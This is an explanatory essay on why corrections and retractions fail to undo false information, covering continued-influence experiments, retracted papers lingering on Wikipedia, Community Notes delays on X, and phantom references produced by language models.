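Swire, Ecker and Lewandowsky (2017) provide better evidence for the retrieval explanation. According to Connor Desai, they corrected common myths and found that people believed the myths more after a long delay than after a short one, and that older people believed them more than younger people did. Time and age both make it harder to remember where a statement came from and whether it was true, but neither obviously makes a gap in a story more uncomfortable.

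Connor Desai and Reimers (2018), in *Comparing the use of open and closed questions for Web-based measures*, reported a result that directly challenges the mental-model explanation. Some of their participants never read the message about the paint and gas and learned of them only from the correction, which said that a closet "reportedly" containing them had been empty. These participants could not have built an account of the fire around the false cause before it was corrected, yet they mentioned it about as often as those who read both the original message and the correction. They may simply have searched their memory for anything that could explode.

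The two explanations are hard to separate, and both may be right. A reader who knows of no better cause has more reason to search memory for one, and the withdrawn cause is the easiest to recall.

### How solid is the effect?

Two meta-analyses, by Chan and colleagues (2017) and by Walter and Tukachinsky (2020), pooled experiments on subjects including invented stories, advertising and scientific retractions. Both found that corrections do not fully undo false beliefs, according to Gonçalves, Libgober and Willis in *Retractions*. There is therefore little doubt that the effect exists, but its size varies widely between experiments.

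Connor Desai and Reimers ran the warehouse story online in four experiments with 476 people. In all four, people who had read the correction still mentioned the paint and gas. A bare correction significantly reduced those mentions in only two of the experiments. The typical laboratory study has been too small to measure a modest effect reliably, which may be why Johnson and Seifert found almost no effect.

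The advantage of supplying another cause is also less certain than the 1993 scores suggest. Two of the online experiments compared corrections that supplied another cause with corrections that didn't. The data from one were slightly more likely if there was no difference, while the data from the other were about four times as likely if there was one. Each group had only 20 to 25 people, so neither result is strong evidence.

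Connor Desai makes a more basic objection, that a careful reader might reasonably conclude that the investigator's second message was the mistaken one. The warehouse story mentions toxic fumes, explosions, oily smoke and intense heat, which all suggest burning paint and gas. The questions may also mislead people. If a researcher asks what caused the toxic fumes, and the story contains only one possible cause, a cooperative person may give that answer even if they know the police withdrew it.

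When Connor Desai tried other stories, the effect appeared in only some of them. She concludes that researchers have relied on a small set of scenarios that don't resemble the situations in which people usually come across false information. That seems a fair criticism of the warehouse story, but it can't explain the results of experiments without a story.

### Do corrections backfire?

A correction that doesn't fully work still helps a little, but in 2010 Nyhan and Reifler reported that a correction could strengthen a false belief. They gave people information suggesting that Iraq had possessed weapons of mass destruction before the 2003 invasion, then corrected it. The result became known as the backfire effect, and if it holds up, it would be a good reason for journals not to publicize minor errors.

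The backfire effect has mostly failed to replicate, as Gonçalves and colleagues note, whereas continued influence has replicated often. The warehouse experiments don't show a backfire effect either. Students in Johnson and Seifert's work gave slightly fewer answers blaming careless storage after a bare correction than with no correction, and a correction did not significantly increase mentions of the false cause in any of the four online experiments.

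Ecker, Hogan and Lewandowsky (2017) found that corrections worked best when they explicitly restated the false claim, perhaps because readers could then see exactly what had changed. This is evidence against the worry that repeating a false claim to deny it backfires by making the claim more familiar. NISO's advice to put "RETRACTED:" before a paper's original title fits this finding.

The people who read about the paint and gas only in the correction are a partial exception, because it gave them a false cause they might never have thought of. But every group in those experiments read at least one of the two messages, so the experiments can't show how much harm the correction did, if any.

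### What else helps

Warning people in advance reduces the effect. Connor Desai describes an experiment by Ecker, Lewandowsky and Tang (2010), who told some participants before they read a story that people often keep relying on information after it has been corrected. This specific warning worked about as well as supplying another cause, and combining the two worked better but did not eliminate the influence. A vaguer warning that the media sometimes get facts wrong helped less. Journal readers seldom get either warning before reading a paper.

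The reason given for a correction also affects whether people disregard the information. Kassin and Sommers (1997) gave mock jurors a wiretap recording and then told them to disregard it, either because the police had obtained it illegally or because it was inaudible. Jurors told it was inaudible returned half as many guilty verdicts as those told it was illegal, and no more than jurors who never knew about the recording. An illegal recording can still be accurate, so the jurors told it was illegal had some reason to keep it in mind.

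Readers may reasonably go on believing the result of a paper retracted for plagiarism, but not one retracted because the authors invented the data. When a retraction notice gives no reason, readers have to guess whether they can still believe the result.

Explaining how a mistake came about doesn't seem to be enough by itself. Connor Desai ran three experiments with corrections that included such an explanation and found no evidence that they worked better than plain ones. Describing the spreadsheet slip in the migraine notice may therefore have limited value. The cases differ somewhat, though, because the swapped labels caused the 40%, while explaining how the police came to misreport a closet doesn't tell anyone what caused the fire.

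In another study that Connor Desai describes, reading a false claim several times increased its influence. Repeating the correction did not reduce that influence below the level left by one statement of the claim and one correction. A researcher who has read a finding in five reviews but seen only one retraction notice is worse placed to discount it than participants who read repeated corrections.

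### Retracting a coloured ball

In the warehouse story, nobody can say exactly how much a sensible reader should still suspect the paint and gas. The economists Gonçalves and colleagues designed an experiment in which the right level of belief after a correction is known.

A computer chooses a "truth ball", which is equally likely to be yellow or blue, and puts it in a box with four "noise balls", two of each colour. It then draws balls one at a time, putting each back before the next draw. Participants see the colour of each ball but not whether it is the truth ball or a noise ball. After two draws, the computer either draws again or reveals whether a randomly chosen earlier draw was the truth ball or a noise ball. If it was a noise ball, its colour gives no information about the truth ball, so the announcement amounts to a retraction.

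After every step, participants state the probability that the truth ball is yellow. An accurate estimate improves their chance of earning about $12 instead of $6.

The right answer follows from counting the balls. Three of the five balls are yellow if the truth ball is yellow, and two are if it is blue. A yellow draw is therefore 1.5 times as likely if the truth ball is yellow, so it multiplies the odds that the truth ball is yellow by 1.5, and a blue draw divides them by 1.5.

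| What the participant has seen | Odds on a yellow truth ball | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow | 1.5 to 1 | 60% |
| Yellow, blue | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| Yellow, blue, then news that the blue was a noise ball | 1.5 to 1 | 60% |
| Yellow, blue, yellow | 1.5 to 1 | 60% |

Cancelling the blue draw leaves the participant with one yellow ball as evidence. Drawing another yellow ball offsets the blue one and leaves the same net evidence. The retraction and the new ball should therefore each raise the participant's belief from 50% to 60%.

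Across all the sequences in the main version of the experiment, a new ball moved people's estimates by 7.4 percentage points on average, and an equivalent retraction moved them by 3.7 points less, or about half as far. Measured on an odds scale, the shortfall was about 55%. At those average rates, someone at 50% would go to about 61% after a new yellow ball but only to about 55% after a retraction of a blue one. An earlier version of the study, *Learning versus Unlearning* (Gonçalves, Libgober and Willis, 2021), reported a shortfall of about a third.

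Neither of the psychologists' explanations accounts for this result. The draws don't form a story, so retracting one doesn't leave a gap in it. Participants don't have to remember the earlier draws, which stay on the screen, and they have no political reason to favor yellow or blue.

Gonçalves and colleagues suggest that retractions are harder to think about than new evidence. A new ball is evidence about the truth ball, but a retraction is evidence about an earlier piece of evidence, and to use it people have to work out what they would have thought without that piece. Participants took nearly 10% longer over a retraction than over an equivalent new ball, and their answers were less accurate and more variable. They did better when the computer retracted the latest draw, since they could go back to their previous answer, but even then they adjusted their answers 35–40% less than for a new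 ball.

The shortfall persisted when the researchers told people to ignore a retracted draw. It was, if anything, slightly larger among people who had answered every comprehension question correctly on the first try, so confusion about the rules can't explain it.

One of their findings is less settled. In the 2021 version, people reacted more strongly to new evidence that came after a retraction, but in the later version they reacted less strongly.

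If these results carry over to science, readers would respond more to a new trial that finds no effect than to the retraction of an old trial that found one, even when the two should count equally. The network model would then overstate how readily people accept retractions, because it assumes that anyone who hears about a retraction believes it at once.

### When holding on to a belief is reasonable

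The computer chose at random which draw to check. Journals retract only the papers they have found to be faulty, so the right answer is different for a retraction.

Suppose a participant has seen two yellow balls, which puts the probability of a yellow truth ball at 69%. The computer then reveals that the second was a noise ball. If it chose that draw at random, the probability should fall to 60%, the value for a single yellow ball. But if the computer only ever reveals noise balls, the probability should fall only to 67%. If the first draw was the truth ball, the computer could only have picked the second, so its choice of the second makes it more likely that the first was the truth ball.

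Someone who stopped at 67% would have done the sum correctly but would appear to be clinging to retracted evidence. Gonçalves and colleagues point out that this could explain some results in the psychological literature, including some that look like backfiring. Similarly, if investigators examine every trial in a field and retract one, the trials that passed deserve slightly more confidence than before, which can partly make up for the loss.

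### Students and published authors

Most of these experiments measured people's reasoning within minutes of the correction, but an author may read a retraction notice years before writing the next review. The results on myths suggest that corrections become less effective over time.

The participants also had nothing to lose by changing their minds. The version of the ball experiment that came closest to testing commitment asked people for an estimate only at the end of each round. They learned that the retracted draw was noise before they had given any estimate based on it, and the retraction still fell short. So a retraction can fall short even when people haven't committed themselves to a belief. But moving a slider on a screen is a small commitment compared with publishing a review, and none of these experiments gave a correction to people who had built their own published work on the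 claim.

Unlike the students, a reviewer can remove a retracted trial's influence on a result completely, by deleting the trial from the table and recalculating the average. The psychology matters most before then, when the reviewer decides from memory whether the calculation is worth redoing. Some of the reviewers who told Avenell's team that the retracted trials had little effect on their findings may have checked, while others may have relied on an impression that the trials had helped to form.

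## Records from Wikipedia, news and social media

Correcting a Wikipedia article can take less than a minute. The editor doesn't have to recalculate an average or persuade a journal to print a notice, so effort can't be the main reason an error stays up for years. Wikipedia keeps every version of each article, so researchers can measure how long an error lasted.

### Retracted papers on Wikipedia

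Shi, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persistence of Retracted Papers on Wikipedia*, compared the Retraction Watch Database with records of the papers that English Wikipedia cites. They found 833 retracted papers cited on 900 pages, for a total of 1,181 citations (counting each paper once per page). They traced these citations through 824,079 past versions of the pages.

| How the citation first appeared | Citations | Share |
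|---|---|---|
| Before the paper's retraction | 608 | 51.5% |
| After the retraction, with no warning in the text | 237 | 20.1% |
| With the retraction mentioned in the text | 336 | 28.4% |

The 845 citations in the first two groups, 71.6% of the total, needed repair. Most of the editors who added them had done nothing wrong, because the journal hadn't yet retracted the paper. The 237 citations added after retraction are harder to excuse. Shi and colleagues suspect that those editors used an old PDF or copied the reference from another work, which are also the most likely reasons researchers cite retracted papers.

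By October 2024, editors had removed 464 of the 845 citations and added a warning to the article's text for another 103. They had done neither for the other 278 (33%). Shi and colleagues didn't count a warning in the reference list as a repair, because casual readers may never look there.

The median time to repair was 1,344 days (3.68 years), measured from the retraction, or from when an editor added the citation if that came later. This can't be an ordinary median, because the 278 unrepaired citations have no repair time. Statisticians call such cases censored, meaning the researchers know only that any repair would take longer than the period they observed.

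A survival curve handles this by showing the share of citations still unrepaired after each length of time. Suppose researchers follow five citations, and editors repair three of them, after one, three and four years. The other two are still unrepaired when the study ends, one after two years and the other after six.

- After the first repair, four of the five remain, or 80%.
- By year three, the citation watched for only two years has left the sample. Editors repair one of the three still under observation, which leaves two thirds of the 80%, or 53%.
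- In year four they repair one of the last two, which leaves half of the 53%, or 27%.

The median is four years, the point where the curve first falls below 50%. Leaving out the unrepaired citations would give a median of three years, which is too short because it excludes the slowest cases.

In the real data, 67.3% of citations were still unrepaired after 1,000 days, but that share fell to 50% over the next 344 days. Repairs were therefore faster in those 344 days than the average over the first 1,000. Shi and colleagues don't explain why.

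Editors took a median of 228 days to repair citations of retracted papers in the physical sciences, 724 days in the social sciences, 1,846 in the health sciences and 2,720 (about seven and a half years) in the life sciences. Pages that cited a retracted paper without mentioning the retraction had more than 250 million views by a rougher, keyword-based count, though many of those readers won't have reached the sentence with the citation.

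The study has no comparison group of citations to sound papers. Editors remove references for many reasons, such as rewriting a section, so some of the 464 removals may have had nothing to do with a retraction. In fact, editors had dealt with 83 of the 845 citations before the journal retracted the paper, and Shi and colleagues left these out of the survival curve. An editor can also delete a reference but keep the sentence it supported, which the study would count as a repair. Both problems make Wikipedia look quicker to correct errors than it is. The study also ignores warnings in reference lists, which makes Wikipedia look slower.

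The data also cover only direct citations, so the encyclopedia article in the migraine example wouldn't be among the 1,181.

### What goes with a faster repair

RetractionBot checks Wikipedia's references against the Retraction Watch Database and adds a warning to the reference list when it finds a match. (RetractoBot, which emails researchers, is a separate project.) Among citations still awaiting repair, editors fixed those RetractionBot had flagged at 2.34 times the rate of the others (95% confidence interval 1.91 to 2.86). No other feature Shi and colleagues examined was more strongly associated with repair.

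To compare flagged and unflagged citations, the researchers counted each citation as unflagged until the bot reached it and as flagged from then on. The bot can't flag a citation that an editor removes in the first week, so grouping citations by whether they were ever flagged would put all the quickest repairs in the unflagged group and make the bot seem to slow repairs.

The bot did not flag citations at random, so something else about the flagged citations could explain part of the difference. The flag plausibly helps, though, because RetractionBot's warning appears on the page itself, where anyone who notices it can act, while RetractoBot's emails go to people who may have stopped working on the subject years ago.

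Wikipedia editors repaired citations at 1.68 times the rate when the cited paper was open access, perhaps because volunteers can read such papers for free. The rate was 1.63 times as high if the article had described the paper as disputed from the start. Having more editors on a page made no significant difference.

### Are famous papers harder to remove?

Repair was slower for papers with more academic citations. For each increase of one standard deviation in the logarithm of the citation count, the repair rate was 0.85 times as high (confidence interval 0.73 to 0.97). Shi and colleagues suggest that editors hesitate to challenge a paper that seems authoritative. The slower repair appears to contradict the finding by Memon and colleagues that famous papers lose more citations after retraction.

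The two studies measure different decisions, though. Memon's team counted new citations, which depend on what authors choose to cite next. An author who has heard about a famous retraction can leave the paper out. On Wikipedia, the citation is already there and stays until somebody removes it. A well-known retraction could easily reduce new citations without prompting anyone to remove existing ones.

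The Wikipedia analysis also separates attention on Twitter (now X) from academic citations, so the 0.85 compares papers that drew similar attention on Twitter but had different numbers of academic citations. Papers with more Twitter attention before the clock started were repaired faster, at 1.62 times the rate for each standard deviation, though this advantage faded with time. The Twitter result fits Memon's finding quite well, since in both cases public attention may help news of the retraction to spread.

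Another possible explanation is that a much-cited paper supports several sentences of an article, so removing it takes more rewriting. Shi and colleagues didn't measure how much of each article depended on the paper.

### How much of Wikipedia is affected?

Fewer than 0.1% of the roughly 1.6 million scientific papers that Wikipedia cites are retracted. In Retraction Watch's *Some Wikipedia citations to retracted papers persist for years, study finds*, Laura Kurek, who studies how Wikipedia's editors maintain articles about the war in Ukraine, said that "Wikipedia eventually gets it right," but agreed that a delay of nearly four years was substantial.

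Haohan Shi replied that the true share is even lower, at 0.034%, but that it mostly reflects how rare retractions are. Both are right, but about different questions. Someone who opens a random Wikipedia article is very unlikely to find a retracted paper cited in it. To judge how well Wikipedia responds when a journal retracts a paper, we need to look only at retracted papers.

Wikipedia doesn't seem to avoid work that journals later retract, either. It cites 2.2% of retracted papers in the health sciences, compared with 0.64% of unretracted ones. Part of that gap must come from articles about scandals, which cite a paper because it was retracted. In the physical sciences, the two shares are almost equal.

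### Planting errors on purpose

Wikipedia's reputation for fixing mistakes quickly comes partly from experiments in which researchers planted false claims to see whether they would be corrected. In one of the first, Alexander Halavais added obscure errors, such as the false claim that *The Rescuers Down Under* won an Oscar for film editing. Volunteers removed all of them within three hours, according to Route Fifty's *Wikipedia comes clean quick* (2006).

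In late 2007, the philosopher P. D. Magnus planted 36 small falsehoods in Wikipedia articles about philosophers, such as a claim that Kierkegaard was mauled by a wild dog as a boy. He removed any that remained after 48 hours. The raw data in Magnus's *Fibs in the Wikipedia* show that editors deleted 15 of the claims, marked three as doubtful and left 18 alone.

Even that slightly overstates how well Wikipedia catches errors, because several editors who caught one false claim went on to undo others from the same internet address. A single discovery could therefore account for three deletions. The same thing may have happened to Halavais.

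Magnus repeated the experiment in 2022, planting 33 of the same claims one at a time from various addresses. Editors corrected 12 of them (36%) within 48 hours. Bayer (2023), in *Readers prefer ChatGPT over Wikipedia*, quotes Magnus as saying that this matches the adjusted result from the first experiment.

In the first experiment, editors deleted or marked 18 claims, 16 of them within nine hours and the other two in the remaining 39 hours. This suggests that editors do most of their checking while an edit is new, and that a claim that survives the first day may last a long time.

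Magnus couldn't show how long the surviving claims would have lasted, because he removed them after two days. Gregory Kohs left false claims in 30 articles for months, and 63% of them lasted for weeks or months, according to Durusau (2015), in *Most misinformation inserted into Wikipedia may persist [Read Responsibly]*. The samples are small and the invented claims were often trivial, but the results agree that editors catch a bit over a third of such claims early and miss most of the rest for some time.

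Wikipedia can be quick to fix vandalism and slow to deal with retractions, partly because some volunteers patrol recent edits. They can catch a planted falsehood that way, but a retraction on a journal's website doesn't create a Wikipedia edit for them to check. Some language editions hold back newcomers' edits until a trusted editor approves them. Bayer describes a study of 17 editions that found this very effective at keeping bad edits out of sight. Holding back edits wouldn't help with most retracted papers, because they were in good standing when editors added them.

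### The Brazilian aardvark

An unsourced error on Wikipedia can also acquire sources later. In July 2008 someone added an invented nickname, "Brazilian aardvark", to the article on the coati, a relative of the raccoon. He gave no source and assumed somebody would notice and remove it.

The name "Brazilian aardvark" did not appear online before his edit. About a year later he searched for it and found it on hundreds of websites. It later appeared in *The Independent*, the *Daily Express*, the *Daily Mail* and *Metro*, and in books from the university presses of Chicago and Cambridge, according to Wikipedia's article *Brazilian aardvark*.

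Wikipedia editors could then cite the press reports as evidence for the nickname, even though journalists had taken it from Wikipedia, directly or through other websites. An editor checking the footnote would find a national newspaper that did use the name. *The New Yorker* exposed the story in May 2014, nearly six years after the edit.

Editors ran into the same difficulty with a false claim that the actor Sacha Baron Cohen had worked at Goldman Sachs. By the time an editor tried to delete it, several British newspapers had printed it, so the editor had to argue against apparently reliable sources. Doyle's program would have dropped the claim as circular, but a Wikipedia editor can't check for circularity when a newspaper doesn't say where it got the claim.

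Comparing dates can sometimes reveal circular sourcing. If every source for a claim is newer than the Wikipedia edit that introduced it, the claim probably started on Wikipedia. The page's edit history makes this check possible, but someone has to doubt the claim enough to look.

### News coverage comes early

Retracted papers get a lot of attention, mostly on social media. Zheng and colleagues collected data on 15,461 retracted articles, which had 15,642 mentions in the news and 404,082 on X, an average of about one news mention and 26 X mentions each. A few notorious papers account for a large part of such totals.

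Peng, Romero and Horvát (2022) studied attention to retracted papers across several kinds of website. Shi and colleagues report that, in this study, retracted papers often got more attention than comparable papers, including from news outlets, and that this attention had often run out before the retraction. People who read about a finding in its first week have moved on by the time the paper is retracted.

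This supports the network model's assumption that people stop sharing old news. It doesn't support the model's suggestion that a late retraction might do better, because in the model some people were still willing to talk about the subject when the late retraction came out.

Papers that were popular before their retraction got significantly less attention afterwards, according to research cited in *Online Engagement with Retracted Articles* (2022). A count of mentions can't show whether this is good news, because people may have stopped spreading the finding or may never have heard about the retraction.

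Retraction Watch reports that journalists who cover a study rarely cover its retraction, but it gives no rate. A proper measurement would count how many of the outlets that covered a paper later reported its retraction or amended the original story. Total news mentions can't be used instead, because an outlet that reports a retraction may never have covered the paper.

Fact-checkers are often late as well. During the 2022 US midterm elections, the median institutional fact-check came out four days after the false story first appeared, according to earlier research cited in *Needs More Ratings* (Laprevotte, 2026).

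### Copies of a news story

Suppose the journalist in the migraine example does hear about the retraction and corrects the article. If other outlets had republished it under a syndication agreement, each has a separate copy on its own website, which the correction doesn't change. The newspaper can send its partners a correction, but someone at each outlet has to find the story and edit it.

Even then, a correction won't reach every copy. No one knows to notify a website that took the text without permission, or a blogger who pasted three paragraphs into a post. Printed newspapers can only run a correction in a later issue, which many of the original readers won't see.

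In 2005 a hoax Wikipedia biography of the American journalist John Seigenthaler named him as a suspect in the assassinations of John and Robert Kennedy. Wikipedia removed the claims in early October, but they stayed on Answers.com and Reference.com for another three weeks, according to *List of Wikipedia controversies*. Seigenthaler was prominent and angry, whereas nobody is pressing for corrections to a copied sentence about a plant extract.

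A link avoids this problem, because everyone who follows it sees the current version, but developers train AI systems on copies of Wikipedia.

### Notes on social media posts

X's Community Notes attach a correction to the false post, so anyone who opens the post afterwards sees both. Volunteers write the notes and other volunteers rate them. X displays a note only if raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. Meta adopted the same basic method in 2025.

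Estimates of the delay differ enormously, partly because researchers start the clock at different points.

- Purnell (2026), in *AI Writers on Community Notes*, measured from the writing of a note to the raters' verdict and found a median of about six hours.
- For health posts, *Beyond the Crowd* (2025) reports a median of 10.4 hours before anyone wrote a note and another 7.2 hours before a verdict.
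- ISD, a think tank that studies disinformation, found a median of more than 15 hours from a misleading post to a helpful note.
- Averages are longer, because a few very late notes pull them up. Laprevotte gives 26 hours from post to published note. Razuvayevskaya, Tayebi and colleagues (2025), in *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd*, give 65.7 hours for notes written between January 2023 and May 2025.

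Fortune (2025) reports a much longer average of 14 days, down from more than 100 days in 2022. X locks a note's status two weeks after somebody writes it, so this average presumably includes many notes on posts that were already old.

These figures cover only notes that got a verdict or appeared, and most never do. Purnell found that X displayed only 8.9% of the notes written by people between September 2025 and March 2026. This is the censoring problem again, in an extreme form. A survival curve that included every note would never fall to 50%, because most notes never appear.

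### How much of the spread is left to stop?

About 80% of the engagement with a post has usually happened by the time a note appears, according to earlier studies that Laprevotte cites. Other studies found that notes cut reshares by 45–62%. If that cut applies to the last 20% of a post's reshares, the note prevents 9–12% of the total. The same note would have prevented 36–50% if it had appeared after only 20% of the reshares.

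This is rough, because engagement includes more than reshares and posts spread at different speeds. But it explains how a note can work well on the posts it reaches while the programme has only a limited effect on the spread of misinformation, as one study of its gradual introduction found.

Corrections work less well in emergencies. ISD sampled widely shared false claims about Hurricanes Helene and Milton in 2024 and found that only 10% received a visible note. Those notes took an average of 46 hours to appear, which would have been too late for someone deciding whether to evacuate.

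### Waiting for agreement

Somebody usually spots the error quickly. *Fact-Checking Comments Precede Community Notes to Misleading Posts on X* (2025) found that 99.3% of the misleading posts in its sample had a fact-checking reply within two hours. X can't simply promote such replies, because posts that nobody had tried to correct also attracted them, though fewer.

Much of the remaining delay comes from the way X adds up the ratings. Its main formula explains each rating by the rater's general generosity, the match between the rater's outlook and the note's, and a score for the note itself. The note needs a score of at least 0.40. To guard against flukes, the formula in effect gives every note about nine imaginary ratings of zero:

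score = average × *k* / (*k* + 9)

Here *k* is the number of real ratings, and the average is how far they exceed what the formula expects from those raters. A note averaging 0.8 needs nine ratings to reach 0.40, and one averaging 0.5 needs 36. Laprevotte found that, of 529,847 unpublished notes that had passed the formula's other tests, 34% would eventually pass if they kept receiving ratings of the same quality. But among such notes old enough to judge, 44% got no further ratings from qualified raters after the first day.

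Writing notes faster therefore doesn't help much. X has let AI programs write notes since 2025. In Purnell's data, raters approved 18.0% of the AI notes for display, about double the rate for human ones. But the median time from writing to verdict was not significantly different, at 6.0 hours for AI notes and 6.3 for human ones. Laprevotte proposes publishing a note once its ratings are at least as strong as those of several notes X has already published. In a test on past data, this rule would have added 35,945 notes, but the notes X also published would have appeared a median of only 0.9 hours earlier.

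Some Community Notes on X fail because raters disagree, no matter how many people take part. After the Los Angeles mayoral primary in June 2026, a post claimed that the candidate Spencer Pratt had received none of the 24,000 votes in a late count. The claim was demonstrably false, and the post drew 4.6 million views. DiResta (2026) reports in *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election* that dozens of people wrote notes correcting the claim, but none won enough agreement to appear.

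## AI-generated errors in the published record

The errors in the earlier sections started in a paper, a Wikipedia edit or a post that somebody could mark or correct. A phantom reference is a citation of a work that does not exist, so there is no original to retract or to list in the Retraction Watch Database. Editors can only correct the papers that cite it, one at a time.

### How a model makes up a reference

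A language model predicts a reference piece by piece, as it does any other text. References are so regular that the model can put authors, year, title, journal and page numbers in the right order even if it can't reproduce the reference for any particular paper. Each part is a likely continuation of the parts before it, but nothing in the process checks that the parts belong to the same paper.

Naddaf and Quill (2026), in *The growing problem of hallucinated citations*, examine an example from a 2025 study in which an AI system cited an article that doesn't exist. The citation was to a 2022 article by three psychologists, on single-session treatments for mental health, in the *Annual Review of Clinical Psychology*. The journal and the psychologists are real. The first psychologist has published on such treatments and has written papers with the other two. The volume and page numbers are plausible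 for 2022. The DOI, a permanent identifier for a publication, begins like the journal's real ones but doesn't link to anything.

Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, had nine models produce 108,000 references on computer science topics without searching the web, to measure which parts of the references were wrong. When asked for fifteen references at a time, the most accurate model got 40% of the titles right but only 13% of the author lists, and 8% of its references were entirely correct. These were fairly small open models, so leading chatbots should do better. The researchers also trained simple classifiers to detect errors using one model's internal activity. A classifier trained on wrong titles did little better than chance at detecting wrong authors, as did classifiers tested on other pairs of reference parts. This fits the idea that a model assembles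 a reference from parts that can fail separately.

Most faulty AI-generated references are distorted versions of real ones. In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, Naser (2026) checked 69,557 citations generated by ten language models against three databases and found no close enough match for 42%. More than half of those unmatched citations were probably real papers with a few wrong details, and another 31% had garbled versions of real titles. The 6% that resembled no known publication made up about 2.5% of all the citations checked.

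A garbled reference is much easier to correct than a phantom one. The computer scientist Guillaume Cabanac noticed that a dentistry paper had cited his 2021 preprint in a garbled form that listed *Nature* as the journal. He reported the error in January 2026, and by March the journal had corrected the paper to cite the preprint. A co-author told Naddaf and Quill that the reference came from a ChatGPT suggestion. If there had been no preprint, the journal could only have deleted the reference, and the authors would have had to find another source for the sentence or remove it.

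### Why the same phantom comes back

Most invented references don't recur, so a title that several models produce usually belongs to a real work. In Naser's data, 95.6% of the titles that three or more models produced matched a real work, compared with only 16.5% of the titles that a single model produced.

The exceptions probably arise where a request leaves few plausible answers. If a handful of authors dominate a small field and most of its titles combine the same few keywords, models trained on similar text may well put the same names and keywords together. Something similar happens with invented people. 404 Media's *The AI ‘Ghosts’ Contaminating Academic Publishing* (2026) describes research on two names, Elena Vasquez and Marcus Chen, that appear together in hundreds of AI-generated documents. They appear as volcano experts, astronauts, podcast hosts and co-authors of academic papers.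 Some of the papers have real DOIs, and 404 Media reports that Google Scholar and Semantic Scholar index the invented authors without checking them.

### "Education Governance and Datafication"

In December 2025, Ben Williamson, an academic journal editor, received a manuscript that cited a paper under his name that he had never written. The supposed paper was about "datafication", the practice of turning more and more of an activity into data. He searched for the title and found a second version that listed a co-author, as Williamson (2026) recounts in *Tracing the social half-life of a zombie citation*.

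| Supposed authors | Year | Supposed journal | Volume and pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Williamson | 2021 | *European Educational Research Journal* | 20(3), 279–296 |
| Williamson and Nelli Piattoeva | 2022 | *Education and Information Technologies* | 27, 3515–3531 |

Williamson, who works on education, governance and datafication, has published in the first journal and has written with Piattoeva, though never for the second journal. According to a summary by Digital Humanities Now, *How unique are hallucinated citations offered by generative Artificial Intelligence models?* (2026) argues that the phantom paper, which combines real names, journals, dates and keywords, is a predictable product of how models generate text.

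A nonexistent paper had 43 citations on Google Scholar by the time the librarian Tay wrote about it in *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025*. Google Scholar tries to match each reference in the papers it indexes to a work in its database. When it can't find a match, it may create a bare entry marked "[CITATION]", with no abstract and usually no link, and count citations to it. This is useful for real works that exist only in print, but it also gives a phantom paper an entry and a citation count, which a hurried author may take as proof that the paper exists. The reference can then spread into library systems and reference software. Tay points out that a library catalogue may even let readers request a copy.

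AI systems that search the web can make the same mistake. When Tay asked the free version of ChatGPT to find the paper, it said the paper existed and cited a web page from a journal that had itself cited the paper. The same circular sourcing kept the "Brazilian aardvark" on Wikipedia. The paid version sometimes recognised the paper as fake because it found a social media post in which the supposed authors disowned it. The post served partly as a retraction notice, but only when the search found it. *How unique are hallucinated citations* reports that, in another test, ChatGPT called the paper genuine without web access and non-existent with it.

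It isn't certain that a model invented the paper. Tay found citing papers dated 2019 and 2021, before ChatGPT came out, and suggests that some early citations were human errors, such as merging two real papers into one. Williamson and Piattoeva did publish on related subjects in 2019 and 2020. But Tay acknowledges that the citing papers come from poor-quality sources whose dates may be wrong. A paper actually published in 2019 could hardly have cited either version in the table, since they are dated 2021 and 2022. Google Scholar may also have combined several versions under one entry.

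In 2026 a professor asked Charles Hodges and Stephanie Moore for a copy of their 2023 paper on online teaching to share with students, but they had never written it, according to Inside Higher Ed's *Journal submissions riddled with AI-created fake citations* (2026). Çıtak (2025) reports that Andrew Heiss, who studies public policy, found dozens of published articles citing variations of non-existent studies.

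*GPT-fabricated scientific papers on Google Scholar* found that Google Scholar lists published AI-generated papers alongside reputable research, but publishers can at least retract the AI-generated ones.

### Phantom references before chatbots

Phantom references, which cite papers that don't exist, are older than language models. Elsevier's instructions to authors once illustrated the correct reference format with an invented paper by Van der Geer, Hanraads and Lupton, "The art of writing a scientific article". In *The mystery of the phantom reference*, Harzing and Kroonenberg (2017) investigated why other papers were citing it.

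The phantom reference had almost 400 citations, nearly 90% of them in conference papers, according to Retraction Watch's *The “phantom reference”* (2017). Many of the citing authors had poor English. Harzing suspected that some had written their papers in a template and left the example reference in, either by mistake or because they didn't realise they should remove it. Nearly two thirds of the conference papers were in a series published by Elsevier itself.

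British, Dutch and Austrian newspapers then covered the story, as did many blogs, according to *The phantom reference strikes again* (Harzing, 2019). Two years later the count had passed 500, by Harzing's figures. Authors who leave a template's example in place have no reason to look it up, so they would be unlikely to see the news.

Phantom references could already spread without AI, but chatbots have greatly increased the supply of new ones. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the share of references that researchers couldn't match to any known work was roughly stable before 2023. It rose sharply that year and fastest from mid-2024.

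### Counting the fakes

Authors misspelled titles and mixed up years long before chatbots, so an audit has to separate invented references from careless ones. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), an audit of computing education research, counts a reference as fabricated only if repeated manual searches find no such publication and some of its details are demonstrably false. A reference with a missing author or journal doesn't count if the remaining details are correct and identify a real work.

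Maxim Topaz and colleagues audited 97.1 million references in biomedical papers and found 4,046 fabricated ones, spread across 2,810 papers. Their audit, published in *The Lancet*, used AI to distinguish fabrications from formatting problems, such as informally shortened titles. Retraction Watch described the results in *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis*. In 2023, one paper in 2,828 had a fabricated reference. That rose to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. The team tested the method on 500 records, but Ella Flemyng, head of research integrity at Cochrane, said the team had published too few details about how the method worked.

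Zhao and colleagues searched for the titles of 111 million references, without judging them individually. The references came from 2.5 million papers in three preprint collections (arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN) and one collection of journal articles (PubMed Central). Their software looked for each title in two large databases, allowing for small spelling differences. For titles it couldn't find, they used a language model to remove non-academic sources and repair titles the software had copied badly. Then they searched Google Scholar for the remaining titles.

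Some real works still had no match, so the researchers subtracted the rate of unmatched references from before chatbots were common. If 1.2% of references had no match then and 1.6% have none now, they would attribute the extra 0.4 percentage points to AI. This method can't identify which references are fake, but it removes ordinary carelessness from the total as long as people haven't become more careless and real works haven't become harder to find.

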